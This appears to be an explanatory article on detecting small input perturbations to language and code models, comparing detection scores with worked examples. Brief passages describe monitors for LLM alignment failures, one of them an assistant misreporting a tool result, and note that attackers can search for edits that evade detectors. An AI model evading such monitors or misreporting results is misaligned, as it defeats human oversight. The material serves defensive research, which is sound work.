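# Out-of-distribution detection for language and code models under small input perturbations

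## What a small perturbation is and how its detection is measured

Language models and code models are neural networks that learn from large collections of text or source code. Some classify an input (is this review positive? does this function contain a security flaw?), and others generate text or programs. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to flag, while such a model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than the data its operators take as normal. Most of the work has gone into inputs whose subject or class is new to the model, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A small perturbation is a much finer difference: an edit of a few characters, words or lines that leaves most of the input as it was. Four examples:

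- A typo: "The acting was wonderful" becomes "The acting was wonderfl".
- A synonym: the same sentence becomes "The acting was marvellous".
- A renamed variable: `count` becomes `total` everywhere in a function.
- A bounds check: a C function contains the line `memcpy(buf, src, len);`, which copies `len` bytes into a fixed-size array. A programmer puts `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` in front of it, so that an oversized input can no longer overwrite neighbouring memory.

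The typo, the synonym and the new variable name are label-preserving edits because they don't change the correct answer (the "label"). The review is still positive, and the function still does what it did. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. The bounds check is a label-changing edit if the task is to decide whether the function is vulnerable, because it removes the vulnerability, but it is label-preserving if the task is to identify the programming language.

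A good model has to keep its answer when a typo is introduced and change it when a bounds check is added, although the two edits may be about the same size. Models fail at both. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) reports that some vulnerability detectors rate a repaired function as more likely to be vulnerable than the original, partly because repairs make code longer.

The assumption that a small perturbation preserves the label can also fail. Changing one letter can turn "the film was not good" into "the film was now good", which reverses the label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, point out that character edits rely on people's ability to read through misspellings, while word substitutions need a synonym list or some other constraint to keep the meaning. They also describe datasets in which annotators rewrote film reviews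 to fit a different label but kept most of the text.

Edits also differ in where they come from. Random edits are the easiest to produce. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, replaced single characters in programming prompts with random letters, and in other runs scrambled three characters of a word or swapped a whole word for a similar one. Naturally occurring edits are those people actually make. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) takes them from the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. Adversarial edits are found by searching for a change that makes the model fail, using the model's gradients, its output scores, or only its final answers. A failure rate under random edits is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for edits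 that evade it.

### What an edit does inside a model

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model family splits text differently. The Python prompts that Sternfeld and colleagues used average 100 tokens for Qwen3-Coder and 118 for DeepSeek-Coder. A typo can break a common word into several rare fragments, so one changed character may change more than one token.

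The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token. ("Embedding" can also mean a single vector that represents a whole input.) The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Because the layers mix information between tokens, editing one word can change the hidden states of unedited words.

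A base model is the pretrained network on which someone builds a classifier, a generator or a detector. Fine-tuning means training it further on examples of a particular task. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) fine-tuned two base models, the small encoder CodeBERT and the larger generative model Qwen2.5-Coder, to predict whether C or C++ code is vulnerable.

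CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. If a repair comes after that point in a long function, the model receives the same tokens for the versions before and after the repair, so any score computed from it is the same for both. For pairs longer than 1,500 characters, Ievtushenko and colleagues therefore kept only the changed lines and up to eight lines of surrounding code. This ensures that the edit reaches the model, but it requires knowing where the repair is, which nobody knows when scanning new code.

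### Normal compared with what?

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the data that a detector takes as normal, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. The boundary is unclear when inputs change gradually. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the data determines the step at which the pictures become OOD, so the researcher has to choose. Typos pose the same problem, because there is no natural boundary between one typo in a page, which is ordinary, and one in every word, which is not.

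Large pretrained models pose a further difficulty because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data. A corpus scraped from the internet presumably contains misspellings, every common variable name, and both vulnerable and repaired versions of well-known functions. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 in which they expected no typos. A typo is therefore OOD by construction for that model, but nobody can say this with confidence about Llama 3.1 8B, which they also tested. The converse mistake is also possible, since a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

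The practical solution is to choose a fixed reference set, such as the training split of a benchmark or a sample of last month's traffic, and to call an input OOD only relative to that set. Without a reference set, the claim that a text is OOD for a commercial language model has no definite meaning.

Detecting text from a new source is a different task from detecting a small edit to one input, even when a reference set is available. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews changes vocabulary, length and subject together, and a detector can use each of these changes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) calls such a move a background shift when the features that determine the label stay mostly the same, and a semantic shift when those features change, as when a new class appears. A small edit to one input changes very little and leaves the detector's other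 clues as they were.

Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test both new sources and small perturbations in one benchmark. Their normal data are functions from GitHub with their comments. The OOD data include questions and answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, as well as the same GitHub functions with a few words of the comment shuffled or with one variable used where the programmer meant another. An average score over this mixture can hide a detector's failure to catch the misused variables if it does well on the forum posts.

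A function with a renamed variable could easily have been in the reference set with that name, so it is normal on its own. It differs only in that it was produced by editing normal data. Detecting edits therefore means distinguishing two sources whose outputs largely overlap, and the overlap limits how accurate any detector can be.

### Three targets

People who build detectors want to find one of three things, and published results often slide between them:

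1. a changed or unfamiliar input,
2. an input on which the model will err,
3. a prompt for which the model will generate faulty code.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated unfamiliar inputs and model errors as related problems and tried the same score on both. Guérin and colleagues went further, arguing that safety requires detecting errors and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. Replacing the model changes the scope but not whether an input comes from the reference source.

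How far the two can come apart is visible in the typo experiments of Suresh and colleagues, who used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-4o mini answered 82.10% of the clean questions correctly. With a typo in 75% of the words it still got 68.78% right. So a question can be plainly corrupted and the answer correct, and a detector of typos that flagged all these questions would mostly be interrupting a model that was doing fine. Meanwhile about 18% of the clean questions received a wrong answer, and a perfect detector of typos would let every one of them through. (The typos do matter: accuracy fell by 13 points, and the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano dropped from 91.26% to 86.45% with typos in only 5% of the words.)

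A change of source does not always cause errors either. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, a classifier fine-tuned on short film reviews reached 93.8% accuracy on reviews of the same kind and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses.

The common scores do not quite measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe that a model's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label to assign, and that distance between internal representations measures whether those representations are unusual. An input from outside the distribution can still produce a confident answer and an ordinary-looking representation. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to text.

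Faulty generation has to be measured separately because there is no single correct output to compare with. Sternfeld and colleagues used a benchmark that tests separately whether the code for each programming task works and whether it is secure. One of their prompts asked for a function that unpacks an archive. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", DeepSeek-Coder left out the check that had stopped files from being written outside the destination folder.

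Catching the stray "V" would not solve the problem, because the unedited prompts often failed as well. The share of original prompts that led to code that was both working and secure ranged from 10% for CodeLlama on C to 56% for Qwen3-Coder on Python. Some edits even turned bad code into good code. A detector of changed prompts would therefore flag a quite different set from a detector of dangerous prompts.

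### Measuring a detector

Whatever the target, a detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score may come from the model's output probabilities, from distances between representations, or from the disagreement of several models. Call the inputs it should flag positives and the rest negatives. Two rates describe its behaviour at a given threshold:

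- true-positive rate = flagged positives ÷ all positives
- false-positive rate = flagged negatives ÷ all negatives

Suppose three clean inputs score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three perturbed ones score 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.25 flags two of the three perturbed inputs and one of the three clean ones, so the true-positive rate is 2/3 and the false-positive rate is 1/3. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce either.

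The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Three perturbed and three clean inputs give nine pairs to compare. The perturbed score of 0.15 is higher than one clean score, 0.30 is higher than two, and 0.60 is higher than all three. The perturbed score is therefore higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67 (a tie would count as half a pair). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest, as a rule of thumb they call debatable, that 0.9 and above is excellent, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, and anything below 0.6 is a failure.

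Suppose the perturbed inputs are edited versions of the clean ones, in the same order. Then each edit raised the score by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.30, and from 0.40 to 0.60. The AUROC is still only 0.67, because the clean inputs' scores differ from one another by more than an edit adds. A score can therefore respond to every small perturbation and still be of little use, since a deployed detector receives only one version of the input and has no original to compare it with.

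Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of clean inputs the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of the positives. The example has only three positives, so the detector must catch all of them. This requires a threshold below 0.15, at which the detector also flags two of the three clean inputs.

The meaning of a false positive rate depends on which class is called positive. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* treats OOD inputs as positive, so a rate of 40% means that 40% of normal inputs are wrongly flagged as OOD. Yan and colleagues treat in-distribution (ID) inputs as positive and set the threshold to keep 95% of them, so a rate of 40% would mean that 40% of OOD inputs go undetected. The two rates are not comparable. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the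 score leaves it unchanged.

None of these measures depends on how common perturbed inputs are, but in use this can greatly affect the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are perturbed and a detector catches half of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 50 of the 100 perturbed inputs and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 5% of its 1,040 alarms are correct. On a balanced test set of 5,000 perturbed and 5,000 clean inputs, the same detector would raise 2,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, and 83% of its alarms would be correct.

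Even a very good detector can produce as many false alarms as true ones when attacks are rare. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a detector that finds 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every 100 harmless events, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are right, alongside the share of positives caught.

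The share of positives depends on what the detector is meant to find. Deliberate attacks may be rare, but typos in hurried prompts surely are not, and insecure generated code was common in the experiments of Sternfeld and colleagues. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are perturbed and a detector catches 50 of those 100, at least half of its alarms will be correct only if it raises no more than 50 false alarms on the 9,900 clean inputs, a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

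## How the detection scores are computed

The scores a detector can compute depend on how much access its operator has to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić et al., 2023) groups methods by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the model's outputs. White-box methods also use the weights and hidden states, which are available to anyone who downloads an open model. Open-box methods need something from training as well, such as the training data, a validation set, or the ability to train the model differently. Published comparisons tend to ignore these differences, so a score that requires five training runs can appear in the same table as one that the model already produces with every prediction.

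### Confidence

A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

probability of a class = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest softmax probability as their score and flagged inputs with low scores. For example, logits of 4 and 1 give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047, so the score is 0.953. They also warned that this score is misleading when read on its own as the chance that the answer is right. The score remains a standard baseline, and Ievtushenko and colleagues compared their distance scores with it in 2026.

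Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. It is the sum of −p × log p over the classes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. With only two classes, the larger probability determines the entropy, so both scores rank inputs in the same order. Switching scores therefore doesn't improve a detector built on a classifier whose only outputs are "vulnerable" and "safe".

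Both scores discard the overall level of the logits. Adding 4 to each logit in the first example gives 8 and 5, and the probabilities are still 0.953 and 0.047. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The energy is −4.05 for logits of 4 and 1, and −8.05 for 8 and 5. An input with a higher energy is treated as more unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its largest probability was 1.0 for a normal photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

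The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel, and the softmax probability loses some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the probability of the input itself, because training lowers the energy of training examples. Training may well leave familiar inputs with low energy, but the usual loss doesn't guarantee it. That loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the loss.

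One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier with a penalty for normal inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* introduced this method for images, and *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applied it to code. The method requires examples of outliers. For small perturbations, these would presumably have to be edited inputs, and the fine-tuned classifier might detect only the kinds of edit it was trained on.

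The largest logit by itself is a simpler score related to the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) still uses the largest probability, the largest logit and the energy as baselines. It reports that the logits worth including, and whether they should raise or lower the score, vary between networks.

Confidence scores require almost no computation beyond the prediction. The first two scores need an interface that returns probabilities, but the energy score needs one that returns logits, since the probabilities don't determine the overall level of the logits.

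An edit changes these scores only if it changes the logits. With two classes, the largest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. If an edit narrows the gap from 6 to 5, the probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9933. The small size of this drop doesn't in itself lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the gaps of unedited inputs may easily differ by more than 1, so an edited input may still have a larger gap than some unedited ones. An edit can also widen the gap, making the input look more normal than the original.

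For the same reason, rescaling the probabilities may not improve detection. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, fitted on a validation set, to make the probabilities more realistic. With two classes, this doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

### Likelihood

A generative language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text of n tokens:

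perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens) ÷ n)

If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Suppose an edit replaces one token with another whose probability is 0.0001, which is 2,000 times lower, and all other tokens keep their probabilities. In a text of n tokens, this multiplies the perplexity by the n-th root of 2,000. The perplexity rises from 5 to 10.7 if the text has 10 tokens, to 5.4 if it has 100, and to 5.04 if it has 1,000. Perplexity surely varies by more than that between ordinary texts.

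An edit is easier to detect than in this example if it splits a word into several unlikely tokens or makes the tokens after it harder to predict.

Dilution also occurs in practice. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model on harmless conversations and used its perplexity on new conversations to flag unusual ones. The score worked well when many tokens were surprising, as in replies full of flattery. But when an assistant misreported the result of a function call, only a few tokens were surprising, and averaging over the conversation diluted the signal.

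Scoring a text by its least likely token instead of the average would avoid the dilution. But long texts usually contain a rare token, such as a surname or a serial number, so this score would tend to flag long inputs.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, but an edit can fix or introduce a bug without containing any unexpected tokens. The bounds check `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` is ordinary C, and a language model may assign a high probability to each of its tokens. A wrong variable can be just as predictable if it also appears a few lines earlier.

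The score requires the probabilities of the input's tokens, which an interface that returns only generated text does not provide. It also requires a model that predicts text from left to right. CodeBERT does not do this, so anyone running a CodeBERT classifier would need a second model and would have to run it once on each input. The second model's training data define what counts as normal. With an off-the-shelf model, the score compares the input with the pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning the model on the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did, makes the score reflect the data of interest more closely.

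### Distance to class means

Distance scores compare an input's embedding with those of reference inputs, so computing them requires hidden states and a reference set. Jelenić and colleagues classify them as open-box for this reason, though an operator without the original training data can sometimes use a sample of normal traffic as the reference set.

The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance, a measure from the 1930s that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to the internal representations of image classifiers. The procedure is:

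1. Average the embeddings of the reference inputs in each class to get a mean m for that class.
2. Compute a covariance matrix S from the deviations of all reference inputs from their own class means. The matrix describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction, and all classes share it.
3. For a new input with embedding h, compute the squared distance (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m) to each class mean.
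4. Use the smallest of these distances as the score.

Multiplying by the inverse of S expresses distance in units of normal variation. Suppose normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. Moving an embedding 3 away from its class mean in the first direction adds (3 ÷ 3)² = 1 to the score, while moving it only 0.3 in the second adds (0.3 ÷ 0.1)² = 9. A small edit can therefore raise the score a lot if it moves the embedding in a direction in which normal inputs vary little.

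The covariance matrix S takes the most computation. Llama 3.1 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so S has about 16.8 million entries, roughly half of them distinct. If there are fewer reference inputs than dimensions, S has no inverse. Ievtushenko and colleagues use a diagonal version as a baseline. It needs less computation because it keeps only each dimension's variance and ignores correlations between dimensions.

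A detector that ignores correlations can miss an edit. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An edit that raises both by 1 gives a squared distance of about 1, but an edit that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1 gives about 200. The diagonal version, which ignores the correlation, gives 2 in both cases.

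Other variants share the name "Mahalanobis". *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate covariance matrix for each class. Feng and colleagues fit a single distribution to the embeddings of all their harmless conversations. Two results labelled "Mahalanobis" may therefore come from rather different scores.

### Where one Gaussian fails

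The Mahalanobis score suits embeddings that form a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, around each mean. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by noting that if the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, the class probabilities have the same form as softmax. Embeddings of other shapes can produce the same probabilities, however, so a softmax classifier's embeddings need not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a statistical test to the embeddings of an image classifier and found that they were not Gaussian.

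The trouble is easy to see on a line. Let six reference inputs have embeddings at −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6. A single Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25.7. Now consider two new inputs, one at 0, in the empty space between the clusters, and one at 5.5, inside the right-hand cluster:

| New input | Squared Mahalanobis distance, one Gaussian | Distance to nearest reference input |
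|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5.5 | 1.18 | 0.5 |

The single Gaussian gives the input at 0 the most normal score possible, although no reference input is near it. The distance to the nearest neighbour ranks the two inputs correctly.

A separate mean for each cluster would also solve the problem. Lee's procedure supplies this if the clusters match the classes, but in code they often don't. Ievtushenko and colleagues point out that vulnerable functions cluster by type of weakness, project and style of repair, while their classifier has only two classes, so they use nearest neighbours.

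### Distance to the nearest reference inputs

Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, measure the ordinary distance from the new input to each reference input, and use the distance to the k-th nearest as the score. They choose the threshold so that it accepts, say, 95% of normal inputs, which requires no example of an unusual one. Ievtushenko and colleagues use a close relative:

score = 1 − average cosine similarity to the k nearest reference inputs

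Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures give the same nearest neighbours. The scores differ in that Sun and colleagues use only the k-th neighbour, while Ievtushenko and colleagues average over all k.

The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, one odd or mislabelled reference input can make everything near it look normal. With k = 50, a genuine group of 20 similar functions looks unusual, because most of each function's 50 nearest neighbours lie outside the group. Ievtushenko and colleagues tried eight values from 1 to 100, and Sun and colleagues considered values up to 5,000 on their larger image sets.

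The detector needs no fitting, but it must store the embedding of every reference input and search those embeddings each time it scores a new input. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored items.

An edit raises the score only if it moves the input away from all of its near neighbours. In the number-line example, moving an input from 5 to 5.3 leaves it well inside its cluster, so neither a nearest-neighbour score nor a Gaussian score would flag it. Renaming a variable could even move a function closer to a reference function that already uses the new name.

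### Whitening

The cosine similarity between raw embeddings is high for almost any two texts, because pretrained language models tend to produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. Whitening can correct this weakness. It subtracts the mean of the reference embeddings, rotates the result onto the directions in which those embeddings vary independently, and divides the component along each direction by its standard deviation.

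Suppose the reference embeddings have a mean of (100, 0) and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A function has the embedding (110, 0.2) and its repaired version (110, −0.2).

| Step | Original | Repaired | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (110, 0.2) | (110, −0.2) | 0.99999 |
| Mean subtracted | (10, 0.2) | (10, −0.2) | 0.999 |
| Divided by standard deviation | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 |

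The two versions are almost indistinguishable before whitening and point in clearly different directions afterwards. This is the effect Ievtushenko and colleagues hope for. They argue that syntax and project-specific names dominate the raw embedding and obscure the few tokens that a repair changes.

The numbers in the table were chosen so that the repair shows up in the narrow direction, which may not happen in a real model. Whitening also amplifies everything in the narrow directions, including noise. In an experiment with handwritten digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports variances from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the narrowest direction about 50 times relative to the widest. Ievtushenko and colleagues add 0.00001 to each variance before dividing, which limits the magnification of directions with almost no variation.

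A more basic problem with raw cosine similarity is that it depends on a layer's coordinates, which are only one choice among many. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* shows that stretching these coordinates can change both cosine similarities and nearest neighbours without changing what the network computes, because the next layer can undo the stretch. Whitening gives a standard choice of coordinates, though not necessarily the best one for finding edits.

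The method became popular for comparing sentences before people used it to find unusual inputs. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied it to sentence embeddings, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to select training data. The 2026 paper also shortens the whitened vectors to save storage. In detection, this could hide small edits, because shortening usually drops the directions with the least variance first, and a small edit may show up only in those.

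*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) lists several whitening methods. If a detector keeps all dimensions, these methods all give the same distances and cosines, because their results differ only by a rotation.

Whitening also connects the two kinds of distance score, because the Euclidean distance between whitened embeddings is the Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. A nearest-neighbour score on whitened embeddings therefore uses Mahalanobis distance without assuming that the embeddings are Gaussian. Cosine similarity between whitened embeddings ignores their length, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1 even though the second is ten times as far from the mean.

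### Which layer and which token

A model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and a distance score needs one vector per input. Somebody has to choose the layer and decide how to combine the tokens, which is known as pooling. Three ways of pooling are common:

- **A special token.** CodeBERT's tokenizer puts a marker in front of every input, and Ievtushenko and colleagues use its hidden state as the embedding.
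- **The last token.** In a left-to-right model only the last token can draw on the whole input. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *CED*, use it for Llama 3 and suspect that it may not fully capture the context.
- **The average of all tokens.** This gives every token equal weight, and it dilutes small edits much as perplexity does.

In a 200-token input, an edit that shifts one token's hidden state by a distance of 1 and leaves the others unchanged moves the average hidden state by 0.005. The shift usually spreads to other tokens, but in a left-to-right model it can spread only to later ones. A change in the last line of a function therefore leaves most of the hidden states in the average unchanged. An edit anywhere in the input can change the last token's hidden state, but won't necessarily do so.

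The choice of layer matters because lower layers tend to reflect spelling and syntax, while upper layers reflect meaning and the fine-tuning task. Feng and colleagues note that a model can collapse distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data. A sentiment classifier that has learned to ignore typos might therefore represent them in an early layer but hardly at all in the last. This helps the classifier answer correctly but makes typos harder to detect from the last layer alone.

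Most detectors use the last layer. Darrin and colleagues criticise this and combine all layers instead. They compute a distance for every layer and class, merge the distances across layers into one score per class, and take the smallest score. They try merging with simple averages and with anomaly detectors that learn which combinations of layer scores are typical of normal inputs. Lee and colleagues had already combined layers in 2018, using weights learned from validation examples.

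Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on held-out data, which must include the kind of edit the detector should find and must be separate from the test set. Trying 13 layers on the test set and reporting the best one overstates how well the detector would work in use.

Training can also change the embeddings. Ievtushenko and colleagues fine-tune CodeBERT with a contrastive loss, which pulls functions with the same label together and pushes functions with different labels apart. Each batch contains four vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, so the model is always trained to separate nearly identical functions. This encourages the embedding to change when an edit changes the label, but not when an edit only renames a variable.

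### Ensembles

An ensemble score measures how much several models agree. The standard method, called a deep ensemble, trains the same network several times from different random starting points. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 50 members for each of three image tasks. Five is more common for language models, and Jelenić and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both used five. A five-member ensemble takes about five times as much computation as a single model, both in training and for every prediction.

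Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that requires only one trained model, but repeated passes over each input. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over the same input give different answers. Jelenić and colleagues ran 30 passes per input. They and *CED* still included the method as a baseline in 2023 and 2024.

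Averaging the members' probabilities gives a confidence score like any other. The extra information is in their disagreement:

disagreement = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose five classifiers each estimate the probability that a review is positive. In one case, all five give 0.9. In another, four give 0.99 and one gives 0.54.

| Probabilities of "positive" | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
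|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.142 |

A score based only on the mean prediction is the same in both cases. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members, differs because in the second case four members are almost certain and one is nearly guessing.

Other ways of summarizing the same predictions give different results. The variation ratio, which Weiss and Tonella also describe, is the share of members whose prediction differs from the overall choice. It is 0 in both cases, since even the member that gives "positive" a probability of 0.54 predicts "positive". Feng and colleagues instead use the highest score from any single member. If that score is the probability of "negative", it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

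Disagreement is supposed to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4. Every member of a good ensemble should give each answer a probability of about 50%, so the entropy is high and the disagreement is zero. A Roman numeral IV is clear to people, but an ensemble trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for an answer, and its members may give different answers.

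An edit raises the disagreement only if it affects the members differently. Five classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model share its tokenizer and most of what it learned in pretraining, so a typo may well shift all five predictions in the same direction. If all five become confident in the same wrong label, the disagreement stays close to zero. Feng and colleagues report that the outputs of their five members were highly correlated, which made the ensemble behave much like a single model.

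### Scores from inside the network

BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution) scores an input by how the model transforms it between layers, rather than by where its representation ends up. Jelenić and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for text classifiers. They reasoned that training makes the transformation from one layer to the next smooth for familiar inputs, so that a slight change in one hidden state causes only a slight change in the next. The transformation might be less smooth for unfamiliar inputs.

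Each entry of the Jacobian matrix gives the rate at which one number in the next layer changes when one number in the current layer changes. BLOOD squares all the entries and adds the squares. If a layer doubled one number and left another unchanged, the entries would be 2, 0, 0 and 1, and the score would be 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5.

Computing the full matrix takes a lot of computation when each layer has hundreds of numbers, so BLOOD estimates the sum. It nudges the hidden state slightly in a random direction v, measures how far the next layer's output moves along another random direction w, and squares the result. The average of many such measurements approaches the exact sum. Jelenić and colleagues use 50 pairs of directions for each step between layers, and report either the average over all steps or the estimate for the last step only.

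BLOOD needs the model's weights but no training data, so it can be used on a downloaded model whose training set is secret. A small edit raises the score only if it moves the hidden state to a region where the network reacts more sharply. If the hidden state hardly moves, the score usually hardly changes.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suresh and colleagues used such autoencoders in 2026 to measure how unusual an input is to a language model. For a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes:

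z = ReLU(Wx + b), then reconstruction = Dz

The autoencoder learns W, b and D, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z measures how strongly one feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the total activation, so most entries of z are zero. For their small GPT-2, Suresh and colleagues used 4,096 features to describe hidden states of 512 numbers.

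They expected an unusual input to reveal itself in either of two ways: the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state badly, or it needs more features, including rare ones, to do so. Their score adds the two:

score = (squared reconstruction error ÷ its median on training data) + sum over features of z × log((1 − p) ÷ p)

Here p is the share of training examples on which the feature is active. The weight is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples, 0 for one active on half, and −2.2 for one active on 90%, so rare features raise the score and common ones lower it. Suresh and colleagues say the second part reflects the number of active features, but the formula weights each feature by its strength, so one strongly active rare feature can add more to the score than several weak ones. They call the result an "energy score", but it is unrelated to the energy computed from logits.

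The method requires access to hidden states and an autoencoder trained on the right layer of the right model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used a public autoencoder trained on layer 19 with chat conversations. Those conversations help define what is normal, so source code could score as unusual simply because the autoencoder's training data contained little of it. The score also applies to one token at a time, and averaging it over a long input dilutes the effect of a single edit, as it does with perplexity.

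## Theory: why a small change can go unnoticed

A detector can miss a small edit for three reasons:

1. Edited inputs are as plausible as clean ones. If programmers call a counter `total` about as often as `count`, a function with one name in place of the other looks perfectly normal.
2. The input shows the edit, but the model discards it. A sentiment classifier may treat "wonderfl" exactly like "wonderful".
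3. The model's outputs or hidden states reflect the edit, but by less than they ordinarily vary between inputs, or in a way that the detection score doesn't measure.

A better score can help only with the last problem. If the model discards the edit, a detector has to use the input itself, another layer, or another model. If edited inputs are as plausible as clean ones, nothing computed from a single input will help.

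### Overlapping sources

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of inputs, such as clean and edited ones, differ. A property that an input can have, such as containing the name `total`, may be more common in one source than in the other. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest such difference in frequency over all properties.

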